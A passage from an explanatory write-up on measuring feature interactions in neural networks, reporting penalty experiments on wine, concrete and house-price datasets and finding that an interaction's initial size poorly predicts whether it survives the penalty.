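If c is 1, the network has learned the interaction correctly, and removing it reduces accuracy. If c is 0.5, the network has made the interaction twice as large as it should be, and removing it doesn't change accuracy. If c is 0, the interaction is a result of overfitting, and removing it improves accuracy.

Di Cecco found such an improvement on a small wine dataset. A penalty of λ = 3 reduced the squared error from 0.480 to 0.454, and every penalty tested between 0.3 and 3 improved the result for all ten random seeds. On a concrete dataset, only the weakest penalty helped, and only slightly.

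An interaction's initial size also poorly predicted whether it would survive the penalty. In one run on the house prices, the interaction score for latitude fell from 0.90 to less than 0.001, while the score for average household occupancy fell from 0.011 to 0.002 and ended as the largest. Across 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between an input's initial and final scores averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81 in individual runs. These figures may not apply to language models. An analyst who wants to know which interactions a sequence model needs should measure how much accuracy it loses without them instead of inferring this from their size.
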